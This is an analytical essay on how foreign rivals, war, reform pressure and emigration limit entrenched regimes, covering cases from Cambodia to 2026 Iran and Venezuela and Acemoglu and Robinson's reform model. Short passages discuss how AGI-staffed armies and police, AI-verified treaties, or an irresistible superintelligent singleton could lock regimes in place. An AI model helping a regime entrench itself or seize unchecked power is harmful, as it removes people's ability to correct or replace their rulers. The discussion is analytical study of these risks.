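# Foreign rivals, world government and the external limits on entrenched regimes

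## What an external check on a regime is

An external check is any pressure from outside a state that can remove its regime or force it to change. The clearest example is an invading army. Fear of invasion, the sight of richer and freer countries, and the loss of people and money to them can have the same effect. Historians and political scientists mostly study these pressures separately. Writers on the long-run future, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have a reason to consider them together, because a regime that had dealt with every danger at home would still face other countries.

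Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement led by Pol Pot, came close to being such a regime. Between 1.2 and 2.2 million people died under its rule, which began in April 1975. In May 1978 So Phim led a revolt in the country's Eastern Zone. Pol Pot's forces crushed it and killed as many as 100,000 people there or deported them to die elsewhere, according to Facts and Details' *Decline of the Khmer Rouge and Their Ouster by the Vietnamese*. Some of So Phim's subordinates escaped to Vietnam. On Christmas Day 150,000 Vietnamese troops and 15,000 Cambodian exiles crossed the border with tanks and air support. Two weeks later they captured the capital, according to History Today's *Vietnamese take Phnom Penh*. Heng Samrin, one of the men who had fled, became the leader of the new state.

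This case combined external and internal pressure. Vietnam had decided early in 1978 to support resistance inside Cambodia, and Country Studies' *The Fall of Democratic Kampuchea* traces the Eastern Zone's insurrection to that decision. The rebels lost, however, while the invading Vietnamese army won within two weeks.

### Rulers, regimes and reforms

A regime is the group that rules a state together with the rules by which it holds power. In *New Data Set*, the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) look for the rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leader and policy. They include unwritten rules because many autocracies hide the real ones behind democratic institutions. Their example is Iran, which autocrats have governed continuously since 1925 under two regimes. The first was a monarchy, in which a son succeeded his father,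 and the second, since 1979, has been a theocracy under a Supreme Leader. The theocracy remained the same regime when Ali Khamenei succeeded Ruhollah Khomeini.

Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45% of leader changes brought a change of regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down were replaced by another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leader changes ended in democracy. Counting every dictator's fall as the fall of a regime underestimates the stability of autocracies by about half.

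Iran has since become a test of the distinction. On 28 February 2026 a US-Israeli strike killed Khamenei, and later strikes killed much of the political and military elite. President Trump claimed in March that the campaign had achieved "regime change". But Iran rapidly replaced the dead and kept fighting (Al-Monitor, *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war*, 2026). Khamenei's son Mojtaba became Supreme Leader a week after the strike but stayed out of sight. In *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, Hafezi and McDowall (2026) described his whereabouts in July as a mystery to both Iranians and foreigners. By December Azizi (2026), an analyst at the International Crisis Group, judged in the opinion piece *Tehran Games* that Mojtaba was consolidating power and that hardliners close to him were rising.

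So the strike removed a ruler, and on the definition above the regime is still there. (The line is a matter of judgment. If commanders of the Revolutionary Guards took the choice of leader away from the clergy, say, Geddes and colleagues might well count a new regime, though the flag and the constitution stayed the same.)

Venezuela looks similar so far. US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president for 180 days. MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported in July that it was unclear what would follow. At the end of October, Rodríguez promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but did not say when they would be held (Martinez, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*, 2026).

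Outsiders can also change what a regime does without removing it or its ruler. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation. After an American fleet visited in 1853, the government began rearming, presumably because it feared a fight with well-equipped foreigners. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) takes this example from the geographer Jared Diamond. The reform was forced, but it was hardly a concession to the Japanese public. Rulers who reform in order to survive may make only the changes they need for that purpose.

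A regime is entrenched to the extent that it has made its own removal or reform unlikely for a long time. Finnveden and colleagues sort the past causes of instability in states into foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological and social change that favours new values, and rebellion from within. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI able to do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could weaken most of these threats. An AGI doesn't age. A regime whose army and police consisted of loyal AI systems would have no officers who could turn on it. A coalition that was already dominant would have little to fear from new inventions. All this assumes a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their owners intend. Nobody has solved it yet. If Finnveden and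 colleagues are right, foreign states become the main remaining danger to a regime that does not already dominate the world.

### How outside pressure works, and what can block it

The pressure reaches a regime through four main channels:

- Foreign forces can conquer the state, as the Allies did with Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and Spanish conquistadors with native allies did with the Aztec empire after about a century.
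- The threat of defeat can push rulers into changing their army, economy or laws before anyone attacks.
- Comparison with other countries can cost a regime the belief of its own supporters, which is what the economist Bryan Caplan thinks happened to Communist Party members in the Soviet Union.
- Through exit, people leave the country or move their money and businesses out of it, and the regime loses whatever they would have contributed.

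*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives a slightly different list, which includes invasion, emigration and the example of flourishing societies, and adds that a stagnant state may fall behind its competitors and that foreign technology may reach it. Falling behind threatens rulers only indirectly, because a weak state is easier to conquer and a poor one compares badly with its neighbours. Foreign technology could weaken or strengthen a regime, since rulers can import surveillance equipment as well as printing presses.

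None of these channels affects only bad regimes. Bostrom has in mind states that stagnate or adopt ruinous economic systems, but a strong enough invader can also end a democracy.

There are also four ways in which the channels can close:

- A foreign patron can supply the money, arms or diplomatic cover that a regime under pressure would otherwise lack. (Even after their defeat the Khmer Rouge, and later a coalition they dominated, kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations for years, with American votes.)
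- Deterrence, the threat of unacceptable harm in return, can keep invaders out, while self-sufficiency makes embargoes and emigration cheap to bear.
- Rulers can agree to leave one another alone.
- Rival states can cease to exist, by conquest or by union.

Agreements between rulers have usually been fragile, because either side can break them later. MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, describes how AGI might change that. Two countries would design all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, and each would verify the other's systems by examining the neural networks directly. This would require advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks. If it worked, the treaty could bind both sides indefinitely. MacAskill thinks some treaties of this kind would be desirable, because they would prevent wasteful wars and economic conflict. But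 two autocrats could use the same mechanism to promise never to shelter each other's exiles, from whom a foreign power might otherwise draw a new government, as Vietnam did for Cambodia.

### Several powers, one power, or none outside

How much outside pressure remains depends on how power is spread among states. A multipolar world has several great powers, none able to rule the others. Europe in 1914 was multipolar in this sense: Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary could each hurt the rest, and none could govern them. A hegemon is a state or bloc far stronger than any other, though the others remain formally independent. The United States in the 1990s is the usual example. China and Russia still ran their own affairs then, and an American who disliked Washington could move to Canada. (MacAskill uses "global hegemon" more broadly, for a dominant country or company, a dominant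 coalition, or a global government.)

A world government is a single political authority over all of humanity, and there has never been one. Bostrom calls the League of Nations and the United Nations the two most ambitious attempts so far at a limited version, and both grew out of world wars. The United Nations cannot tax anyone, and any of five countries can veto a Security Council decision.

Bostrom's own term, singleton, is more abstract. It means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, even if the machine kept to a few background tasks such as security and people hardly noticed it from day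 to day.

A singleton might not have a headquarters. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favor one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can check on one another, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. If the code is also detailed enough to coordinate humanity's actions as a whole, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.

A world government and a singleton can each exist without the other. A world government whose provinces kept their own armies would not be a singleton, because it might lose to a rebellion. Bostrom points out that a government of the whole Earth would not be one either if there were independent space colonies within reach. But a hegemon that could stop any other state from ever arming against it, and could redraw borders and set taxes as it liked, would fit his definition even if some two hundred states were still represented at the United Nations.

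### Why fifty years in power is not lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the long-run future locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out, and much less afterwards. By then, far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are roughly those that a very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in by whether key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires specifying who would make the change. MacAskill makes a related objection that the people in power might be perfectly able to change course but never do it.

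On this definition, a regime's long past proves little. Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year. Its chance of lasting 50 years is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36%, and its chance of lasting 500 years is about 1 in 24,000. A regime can therefore be fairly fragile and still last half a century. The Soviet Communists held power for 74 years before losing it. Iran's Islamic Republic has lasted 47 years, and its long-run future is far from settled.

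Finnveden and colleagues consider institutions that last for millions of years. To have a 50% chance of lasting one million years, a regime would have to keep its total yearly risk of ending down to about 1 in 1.4 million. Even a small foreign threat could therefore be enough to prevent it from lasting that long. If the yearly chance of conquest were one in a thousand, the regime could expect to last about a thousand years at most, even if it had eliminated all its enemies at home.

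These sums are based on a constant risk, but MacAskill worries that rulers could keep lowering it. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then uses those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. If each step failed one time in ten, roughly one regime in six would get through seventeen steps, which cover about 1.3 million years. Fifty years in power would still not be lock-in, but it could be long enough to start the process.

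Lock-in can happen even if the regime itself doesn't last. If the United States or China became the global hegemon after the creation of superintelligence, MacAskill thinks its system of government might later change a great deal, but which of the two countries had won could still shape everything that came after.

### Two claims to test

The argument is that rival states limit how far any one regime can entrench itself, and that a single global power would remove that limit. Bostrom makes both claims when he lists the processes that restrain a failing state and adds that they would not operate in a bad singleton. Finnveden and colleagues agree that foreign intervention would no longer be a factor in a highly unified world. MacAskill is more cautious, saying that a one-world government or a truly hegemonic country would lose one historically important source of pressure to change.

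All of them rely on a handful of familiar cases at most, so they offer little evidence for either claim. The first claim would be wrong if outsiders topple or reform entrenched regimes too rarely to matter, or if they prop up as many as they bring down.

The second claim is partly true by definition, since a government of everyone has no outsiders. It is less obvious for a hegemon, whose subjects could still look at other countries and perhaps move to them. Even for a world government, it is an open question whether something internal could provide the check that foreigners used to provide. Bostrom allows that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself, but a bad one would have little reason to do so.

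## Removal by war and foreign intervention

German army officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler with a bomb on 20 July 1944. He survived, his police arrested thousands of people, and no later plot came as close. The regime fell only when the armies of the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and their allies defeated it. Hitler shot himself on 30 April 1945, with Soviet soldiers a few streets away. Admiral Karl Dönitz, his named successor, then ran a government from a town near the Danish border until British troops arrested him on 23 May. In June the occupying powers declared that they had taken supreme authority in Germany.

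So a foreign army can remove a regime that has beaten everyone at home. Most cases are messier than this one.

### How a war brings a regime down

Occupation is the most direct way to remove a regime by force. The invader beats the army, captures the capital, and kills, arrests or chases out the rulers. It then has to take over or break up the organisations that kept them in power, such as the party and the secret police, and find somebody else to govern. Vietnam did all of this in Cambodia. An invader that stops after catching the ruler leaves those organisations free to choose a new one.

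A regime can also fall before any enemy soldier reaches its capital. A losing war uses up money and loyal troops, and officers learn that obeying the ruler no longer keeps them safe. People who were afraid to rebel alone begin to expect others to join them. In late October 1918, German sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle against the British. Their mutiny spread to the cities, and Kaiser Wilhelm II lost his throne on 9 November, while the front still ran through France and Belgium. But defeat does not always bring down a regime. Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in 1991 and faced revolts in most of Iraq's provinces, but he put them down with the troops he had left and ruled for twelve more years.

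Outsiders can also arm a regime's domestic enemies and leave most of the fighting to them. In the 1980s the United States backed rebels against several Soviet-aligned governments, and Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, notes that three of these wars ended differently. The Afghan mujahideen won, but only several years after American support had ended. The contras in Nicaragua helped pressure President Daniel Ortega into holding the 1990 election, which he lost. In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA was defeated.

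The political scientists Hein Goemans, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza built *Archigos*, a database that records how national leaders from 1875 to the end of 2015 took and left office, and whether exile, prison or death followed. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, found that the outcome of a war affects democratic leaders' time in office less than autocrats', and that democratic leaders fare better after leaving. Defeat is therefore more dangerous to autocrats, which gives them a reason to keep fighting a war they have already lost.

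Some of that danger may have existed before the war. Chiozza and Goemans argue in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) that leaders who expect a coup or a revolution have much to gain and little to lose by starting a conflict. If so, some of the rulers who fell after a defeat would have fallen anyway, and the raw figures exaggerate the effect of defeat.

### How often conquerors have erased states

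Conquest can end the state along with its regime. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal calls this state death, which she defines as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. *The Return of Conquest* (Fazal 2022) counts about one state death every three years between 1816 and 1945, when the world had roughly a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

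With some 65 states, one state death every three years is a yearly risk of about 1 in 200 for each. A regime facing no other threat would have had an even chance of lasting around 135 years. But the risk varied greatly between states. Fazal's *State Death*, which draws on two centuries of invasions, found that states lying between two rivals are the most likely to die. Austria, Prussia and Russia had divided all of Poland by 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after fighting both China and Russia. Russia's rulers were far less likely to be conquered.

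Since 1945 the conquest of whole states has almost stopped. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal attributes the decline mainly to a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and then enforced. She adds that nuclear weapons made great powers warier of war, and that trade gave countries access to one another's resources without fighting. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) uses more complete data to show that attempts to seize parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised, although a regime can usually survive the loss of a province.

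Governments continued to remove one another's rulers after 1945, but they mostly stopped changing borders when they did so. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956 and claimed no Hungarian land. Vietnam removed Cambodia's government and claimed only a few disputed islands. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the countries' borders changed little.

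The norm has also protected some very bad rulers. Once nobody was likely to annex their country, the leaders of weak states no longer needed an army that could defend it. Fazal's example, for which she draws on the work of Boaz Atzili, is Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, who could concentrate on extracting the country's resources for himself. (His neighbours got rid of him in the end. Rwanda and Uganda backed the rebels who drove him out in 1997, and neither moved the border.)

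### What comes after an imposed change

Political scientists call these removals foreign-imposed regime changes. The name is slightly misleading because the rest of the regime may survive. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten, who collected the main data, include every case in which one government forces out the effective leader of another state that remains formally sovereign. Their list has 107 cases from 1821 to the overthrow of Saddam Hussein in 2003, according to Peceny. Downes's later book, *Catastrophic Success*, covers about 120 between 1816 and 2008, according to a note by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). That is roughly one every nineteen months. The United States has toppled more than 30 leaders since the start of the twentieth century, according to a Cato Institute notice for a talk by Downes.

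Few of these interventions produced democracies. In the Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, Downes and Monten compare the twentieth-century cases with similar states that had no such intervention. On average, the targets became hardly more democratic than the other states. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies. Results were worst when the intervener removed a leader but left the institutions alone. A ruler installed this way often has few supporters at home and depends on the foreign power, so he would rather not risk a free election.

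Interveners who sponsored elections or built new institutions had more success, but perhaps only because they had picked easier countries. Peceny reports a strong link between such efforts and democracy across all 6,618 observations in the data. When Downes and Monten compared only states with similar wealth and other domestic conditions, the link became much less certain. In *Forced to Be Free*, they conclude from seventy cases that elections are not enough without a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and some earlier experience of representative government.

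Peceny thinks the list of cases may be too narrow. It leaves out UN peacekeeping missions that ended in stable democracies, and American pressure on allies such as El Salvador, where the incumbent stayed but the political system opened up. It also leaves out failed attempts, which would shift the results in the opposite direction. He suspects the additions would cancel out, but says nobody can know without doing the research.

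More than 40 percent of countries targeted for regime change by foreign powers have a civil war within ten years, according to *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Bunk's excerpt from an essay by Downes. Sometimes the violence is part of removing the old regime. Romania's army drove out Hungary's Communist government in 1919, and the next ruler, Miklós Horthy, ordered a campaign of terror that killed about 5,000 people.

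Downes adds that the defeated army may fall apart, scattering armed men across the country before the new government has forces of its own. The new ruler also answers to both a foreign power and his own public, and when they want different things, pleasing one angers the other. Downes (2021) argues in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders* that installed leaders are therefore more likely to lose power by force, especially where the intervener paid little attention to institutions. Downes also writes, in a passage quoted by Sullivan (2011) in *Regime Change Rarely Works*, that knowing the foreigners will probably go home encourages opponents to keep fighting.

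Foreign intervention did not cause every civil war counted in the 40 percent figure. Poor and divided states are already more prone to civil war, and they are also the easiest to invade.

### Germany, Japan, Cambodia, Uganda and Iraq

The best-known occupations had very different results:

| Country | Why the intervener attacked | What it did afterwards | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1945 | German conquests in Europe | The Western Allies held elections and let Germans write a constitution | Lasting democracy |
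| East Germany, 1945 | German conquests in Europe | The Soviet Union put Communists in charge | Dictatorship until 1989 |
| Japan, 1945 | Japanese conquests in Asia and the Pacific | The United States imposed a new constitution but kept the emperor and most officials | Lasting democracy |
| Cambodia, 1979 | Khmer Rouge raids on Vietnam | Vietnam installed Cambodian exiles and kept troops there until 1989 | Civil war into the 1990s, then a new autocracy |
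| Uganda, 1979 | Idi Amin's invasion of Tanzania | Tanzania backed a loose coalition of exiles and left in 1981 | Coups and civil war, then Yoweri Museveni, still president forty years after he took power in 1986 |
| Iraq, 2003 | Suspected weapons programmes that did not exist | The United States dissolved the army and sponsored elections | Sectarian civil war and a weak elected government |

None of the old regimes came back. Occupation is good at ending a regime but much less reliable at determining what replaces it. The intervention in Cambodia failed by Downes and Monten's standard because it did not produce a democracy, but it succeeded as a check on an entrenched regime because the Khmer Rouge never governed the country again.

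Conditions inside these countries explain part of the difference. Germany and Japan already had industrial economies and little ethnic or linguistic division, whereas the invasion of Iraq set off fighting between Sunni and Shia communities. But favourable conditions help only if the intervener is trying to build a democracy. East Germany had the same advantages as West Germany, including the memory of the Weimar Republic, but became a dictatorship because its Soviet occupiers wanted one.

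The collapse of the army does not cleanly separate the cases. The Allies disbanded the German and Japanese armies as thoroughly as the Americans disbanded Iraq's. But Japan's emperor had told his soldiers to lay down their arms, and the occupiers of both countries had enough troops to keep rival forces from forming. The occupiers of Iraq had too few, and large numbers of trained men went home with weapons and no job. Tanzania was too poor to garrison Uganda for long, and the exiles it brought along agreed on little beyond removing Amin.

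### The removals of Maduro and Khamenei

The United States took part in removing two rulers in early 2026 without occupying either country. The first was Nicolás Maduro, who was captured. Venezuela's opposition leader, María Corina Machado, gave President Trump her Nobel Peace Prize medal. He kept it, told reporters that she lacked "the support or respect" to govern, and went on negotiating with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez. According to The SAIS Observer's *Levers of Power* (2026), Washington wanted access to oil and a subordinate government, and has so far got both. Lopez (2026) reported in *Maduro's Successor Calls Raid a New Start* that Rodríguez called the capture the start of a transformation in December, but that the presidential vote still had no date.

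In 1989 the United States invaded Panama to seize Manuel Noriega, who like Maduro faced American drug charges. It then handed the government to Guillermo Endara, who had won an election that Noriega annulled. CSIS's *Why Decapitation Will Not Solve the United States’ Iran Problem* counts Panama among the successes. Venezuela's opposition also had a strong claim to have won an election, in 2024, but Washington chose to work with the old regime.

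According to the SAIS Observer, the quick result in Caracas made killing or capturing leaders look like a dependable method. Valadbaygi (2026) writes in *We know Trump’s endgame. But what is Tehran’s survival strategy?* that the campaign against Iran had an explicit theory: kill the leadership from the air, weaken the security forces and avoid a ground war. That ruled out occupation, so somebody inside Iran would have had to complete the regime's removal.

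There were good reasons to doubt that anyone would take power from Iran's regime. It had already lost top officials in the war of June 2025 and survived. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, pointed out before Khamenei's death that the regime needs only light arms to shoot demonstrators and could store these anywhere. The opposition had no united leadership to take over. The CIA had also judged that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards could replace Khamenei if he died, according to a Reuters report that Drezner quotes in *Good Tactics Do Not Add Up to a Strategy on Iran*.

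The regime was also ready for a succession. Khamenei was 86, and Bocconi University's *Decapitation Without Collapse* says that Iran had been preparing for one since the 2025 war. An interim council that included the president and the chief justice took over at once, and Iranian forces retaliated against Israel and American bases. The American Prospect (2026) found no sign in early March of the senior defections one would expect in a coup.

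By August the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had appointed a set of hardline commanders, according to *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026). *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that he had been badly wounded in the strikes and was still out of sight, and that the war had wrecked an already fragile economy.

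Both removals fit the definition that Downes and Monten use. They left the institutions in place after the leaders were gone, and removals of that kind have the worst record. Less than a year has passed, and many of the civil wars that Downes counts took longer to begin.

### Which regimes outsiders choose to remove

War seems to remove regimes that threaten other states much more often than regimes that only brutalise their own people. Amin's soldiers and police killed perhaps 300,000 Ugandans over eight years without provoking an invasion. Tanzania marched on Kampala only after he had sent his army across its border. The Khmer Rouge had been killing Cambodians for more than three years when Vietnam, whose villages they had been raiding, invaded in force. The regimes in Germany and Japan also fell after attacking other countries. A cautious dictatorship that left its neighbours alone, or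 one with nuclear weapons, would have had much less to fear.

Intervening powers have also pursued their interests at the expense of freer governments. The United States backed coups in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973, though the extent of its role in Chile is still disputed. Each coup replaced a constitutional government with a dictatorship. Iranians overthrew the Shah in 1979, and in 2026 the United States attacked the regime that had replaced him. Foreign armies have also rescued regimes from their own people, as the Soviet army did for Hungary's Communist rulers.

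### Rallying behind a threatened ruler

An attack can make a ruler more popular, an effect that political scientists call rallying round the flag. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90% two weeks later. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 37% of Ukrainians trusted President Volodymyr Zelensky in February 2022, before Russia invaded, and 90% did in May. Fazal notes that nationalist resistance of this kind is hard for an invader to foresee. It is also an important predictor of whether a conquered state will regain its independence. About half of the states that lost their independence by force since 1816 have regained it.

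Dictators too can gain support from a war, at least for a while. On 30 March 1982 Argentine police broke up a large union protest against the military government in Buenos Aires. Three days later Argentine troops landed on the Falkland Islands, and crowds gathered in the city to cheer. That support ended when Britain retook the islands on 14 June. The generals removed their president, Leopoldo Galtieri, within days and held elections the following year.

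Nobody can properly measure a rally where people are afraid to answer a pollster. The lack of defections in Iran could mean loyalty, anger at the bombing or fear of the police. *Survival Is Not Strength* (Mina, 2026) treats the regime's survival and its legitimacy as separate questions. Nazi Germany offers better evidence, because American researchers could interview its people after the regime fell. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found in 1945 that the air raids had badly damaged Germans' morale and their belief in victory, but that Germans had kept working efficiently for as long as they had the means.

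## Why a foreign threat can make a ruler accept reform

A foreign power can change a regime without attacking it, if the rulers fear an attack enough to reform. Without that fear, rulers may resist changes such as railways and reliable courts, even though these make a country richer and increase tax revenue. Emperor Francis I of Austria, who died in 1835, refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country".

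*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) uses the "political replacement effect" to explain why rulers refuse reform. New technology and better institutions increase what a ruler can collect, but they may also make him easier to overthrow. If that risk is large enough, he does better by keeping the country poor. The public can't buy him off by promising future payments, because nobody would have to keep paying him once he had lost power.

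Innovation can weaken a ruler by enriching a rival group, as industry enriched manufacturers rather than landowners. It can also leave him unsure where his enemies are. Suppose he has 12,000 soldiers and knows that three of his twelve provinces are rebellious. He can station 4,000 soldiers in each of the three. If new factories change who is angry and where, he may have to spread them over all twelve, with 1,000 in each. A ruler who has survived so far is presumably good at surviving under present conditions, but he may not cope with new ones.

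### The ruler's decision

The model has one ruler, many citizens and an endless supply of possible replacements. In each period the ruler accepts or refuses a reform. The citizens then learn how costly it would be to replace him and decide whether to do so. A new ruler can still introduce the reform in the same period, and he always does, because he has just taken power and more output means more tax. The calculation uses these symbols:

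- A is the country's level of technology, which in the model equals its output per person. It covers institutions such as property rights as well as machines.
- α is the factor by which reform multiplies A. With α = 1.1, reform raises output by 10%.
- μ measures how costly the ruler is to replace. At μ = 0 he has no advantage over a challenger.
- γ measures how much of that advantage reform erodes, and is at least 1. The ruler's advantage is γμ if he refuses reform and only μ if he accepts it.
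- W(A) is the value of ruling a country with technology A. It consists of this period's taxes plus expected later taxes, which count for less because they come later and he may have lost power by then.
- P keeps a probability between 0 and 1. It turns negative numbers into 0 and anything above 1 into 1.

If the ruler accepts reform, the cost of replacing him, as a share of output, is equally likely to fall anywhere between μ − 1/2 and μ + 1/2. A negative cost means the country would gain by replacing him, perhaps because he is incompetent. The citizens will have the reform whoever rules, so they replace him only if the cost is below zero. His chance of staying in power is therefore P[1/2 + μ].

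If he refuses, the cost of replacing him lies between γμ − 1/2 and γμ + 1/2. He is harder to replace, but the citizens also gain more from replacing him, because a new ruler would introduce the reform and increase output by a share of α − 1. They replace him if the cost is lower than that gain, so his chance of staying in power is P[1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)].

So the ruler compares two values:

Accepting: P[1/2 + μ] × W(αA)

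Refusing: P[1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)] × W(A)

W is proportional to A, since he takes a fixed share of output as tax and his chances of survival don't depend on A. That makes W(αA) equal to α times W(A), and W(A) cancels. He accepts the reform if

α × P[1/2 + μ] ≥ P[1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)].

### Why only the half-secure ruler refuses

Suppose a reform raises output by 10% and halves the ruler's advantage, so α = 1.1 and γ = 2. The table gives the values of accepting and refusing it as multiples of W(A).

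| μ | Chance of keeping power if he accepts | Chance if he refuses | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Accepts |
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 0.66 | 0.60 | Accepts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.80 | Refuses |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 0.88 | 1.00 | Refuses |
| 0.4 | 90% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 | Refuses |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Accepts |

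The ruler refuses when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.41. The lower limit is where 1.1 × (0.5 + μ) equals 0.4 + 2μ. He is certain to survive a refusal once μ reaches 0.3, so the upper limit is where 1.1 × (0.5 + μ) equals 1.

An insecure ruler reforms because refusing would not protect him. At μ = 0 the citizens can easily replace him, and they are more likely to do so if he blocks a 10% gain. A very secure ruler reforms because he can take his share of the gain at little or no risk. A ruler in between blocks reform because his strong position depends on nothing changing. As μ rises, rulers therefore stop reforming and later start again, a pattern that Acemoglu and Robinson call non-monotonic.

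They place the nineteenth-century United States, where politicians competed hard for office, at the insecure end. Britain's landowners were at the secure end. The House of Lords protected their interests into the twentieth century, and they let industry grow even though it lowered the value of their land. Germany's landed nobility, the Junkers, opposed factories in the east for fear of socialism, but became more favourable to industry after the 1850s, when an alliance with industrialists and a constitution full of vetoes had made them safer. Austria-Hungary and Russia were in the middle.

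Income from outside the modern economy makes a ruler more likely to refuse reform, because he would lose that income along with his office and reform does not increase it. In the example, a ruler at μ = 0.45 accepts reform if taxes are his only income. If he also has land that brings in more than about 2.2 times as much as taxes, he refuses (assuming he values next year's income at 90% of this year's). For a ruler with no chance of losing power, the land makes no difference.

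### Adding a foreign enemy

In their section on external threats, Acemoglu and Robinson let the ruler discover that another country may invade in the next period. If it succeeds, he loses everything. Its technology is δ times what his own country had before the decision, and φ measures how severe the threat is. The invader wins if φ times its technology, multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, exceeds the defender's technology. The ruler thus escapes conquest with probability P[1/(φδ)] if he refuses reform and P[α/(φδ)] if he accepts it. Each chance multiplies the matching value from the earlier comparison, so he now accepts the reform if

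value of accepting × P[α/(φδ)] ≥ value of refusing × P[1/(φδ)].

Suppose φδ = 2. The ruler then has a 50% chance of escaping conquest without reform and a 55% chance with it. The range of μ in which he refuses reform shrinks to between about 0.26 and 0.33, so rulers at μ = 0.2 and μ = 0.4 accept reform, but a ruler at μ = 0.3 still refuses. Even a far stronger enemy would not persuade him, because the rule depends on the ratio of the two chances, which measures how much reform helps against the threat. With φδ = 10, his chances of escape are 10% without reform and 11% with it, so the ratio is the same.

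A large enough reform would persuade the ruler. At μ = 0.3 and without a foreign enemy, a reform must raise output by about 17% before he accepts it, but a severe threat lowers that threshold to about 11%.

A simpler illustration, which is not Acemoglu and Robinson's formula, shows how little danger may be needed to make a ruler accept reform if reform removes all of that danger. Let q be the risk that invaders remove the ruler if he refuses, and suppose that accepting makes him safe from them. At μ = 0.3, accepting is worth 0.88 and refusing is now worth 1 − q, so he accepts once q exceeds 12%. In the original formula, a 10% gain in output can't remove a risk that large, because it can eliminate at most a risk of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

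The illustration fits reforms that do a lot for the military and little for the economy, such as buying modern rifles. Rulers have often preferred such reforms. The historian Clive Trebilcock, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, found that the early nineteenth-century Prussian state was interested only in industry "with military utility".

Foreign pressure can also change μ itself. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that defeat in the Crimean War weakened the Russian monarchy at home. In the example, a fall in μ from 0.3 to 0.1 would turn a ruler into a reformer, but a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 would turn a reformer into a ruler who rejects reform. A foreign government that tried to force reform by weakening a very secure ruler could therefore make reform less likely.

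### How well the model fits the evidence

The Ottoman sultans and Chinese emperors look about as entrenched as rulers can be, yet both empires resisted industry for a long time. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that reform may have threatened these rulers unusually badly (a high γ), or that they may have been less secure than they looked. Sultan Selim III began to reform his army and finances in 1792, partly out of fear of Russia. In 1807 the groups that stood to lose, among them an old military corps called the janissaries, together deposed him.

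Selim's fall is good evidence that reform can lead to a ruler's overthrow. It is weaker evidence for the whole model, because either answer would have made the case fit the model and nobody has measured μ or γ independently for 1800. Germany is ambiguous too, since its nobles became more secure at about the time industrial rivals began to threaten them. In the 2006 version of the article, Acemoglu and Robinson call such interpretations "necessarily speculative" and ask for statistical tests.

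*Testing the political replacement effect* (Leonida, Patti and Navarra, 2012) tests the model with data on 102 countries from 1980 to 2005. The results strongly support the predicted non-monotonic relation between political competition and market-oriented reform. This is evidence for the domestic part of the model, but it doesn't establish whether foreign threats change a ruler's decision to reform.

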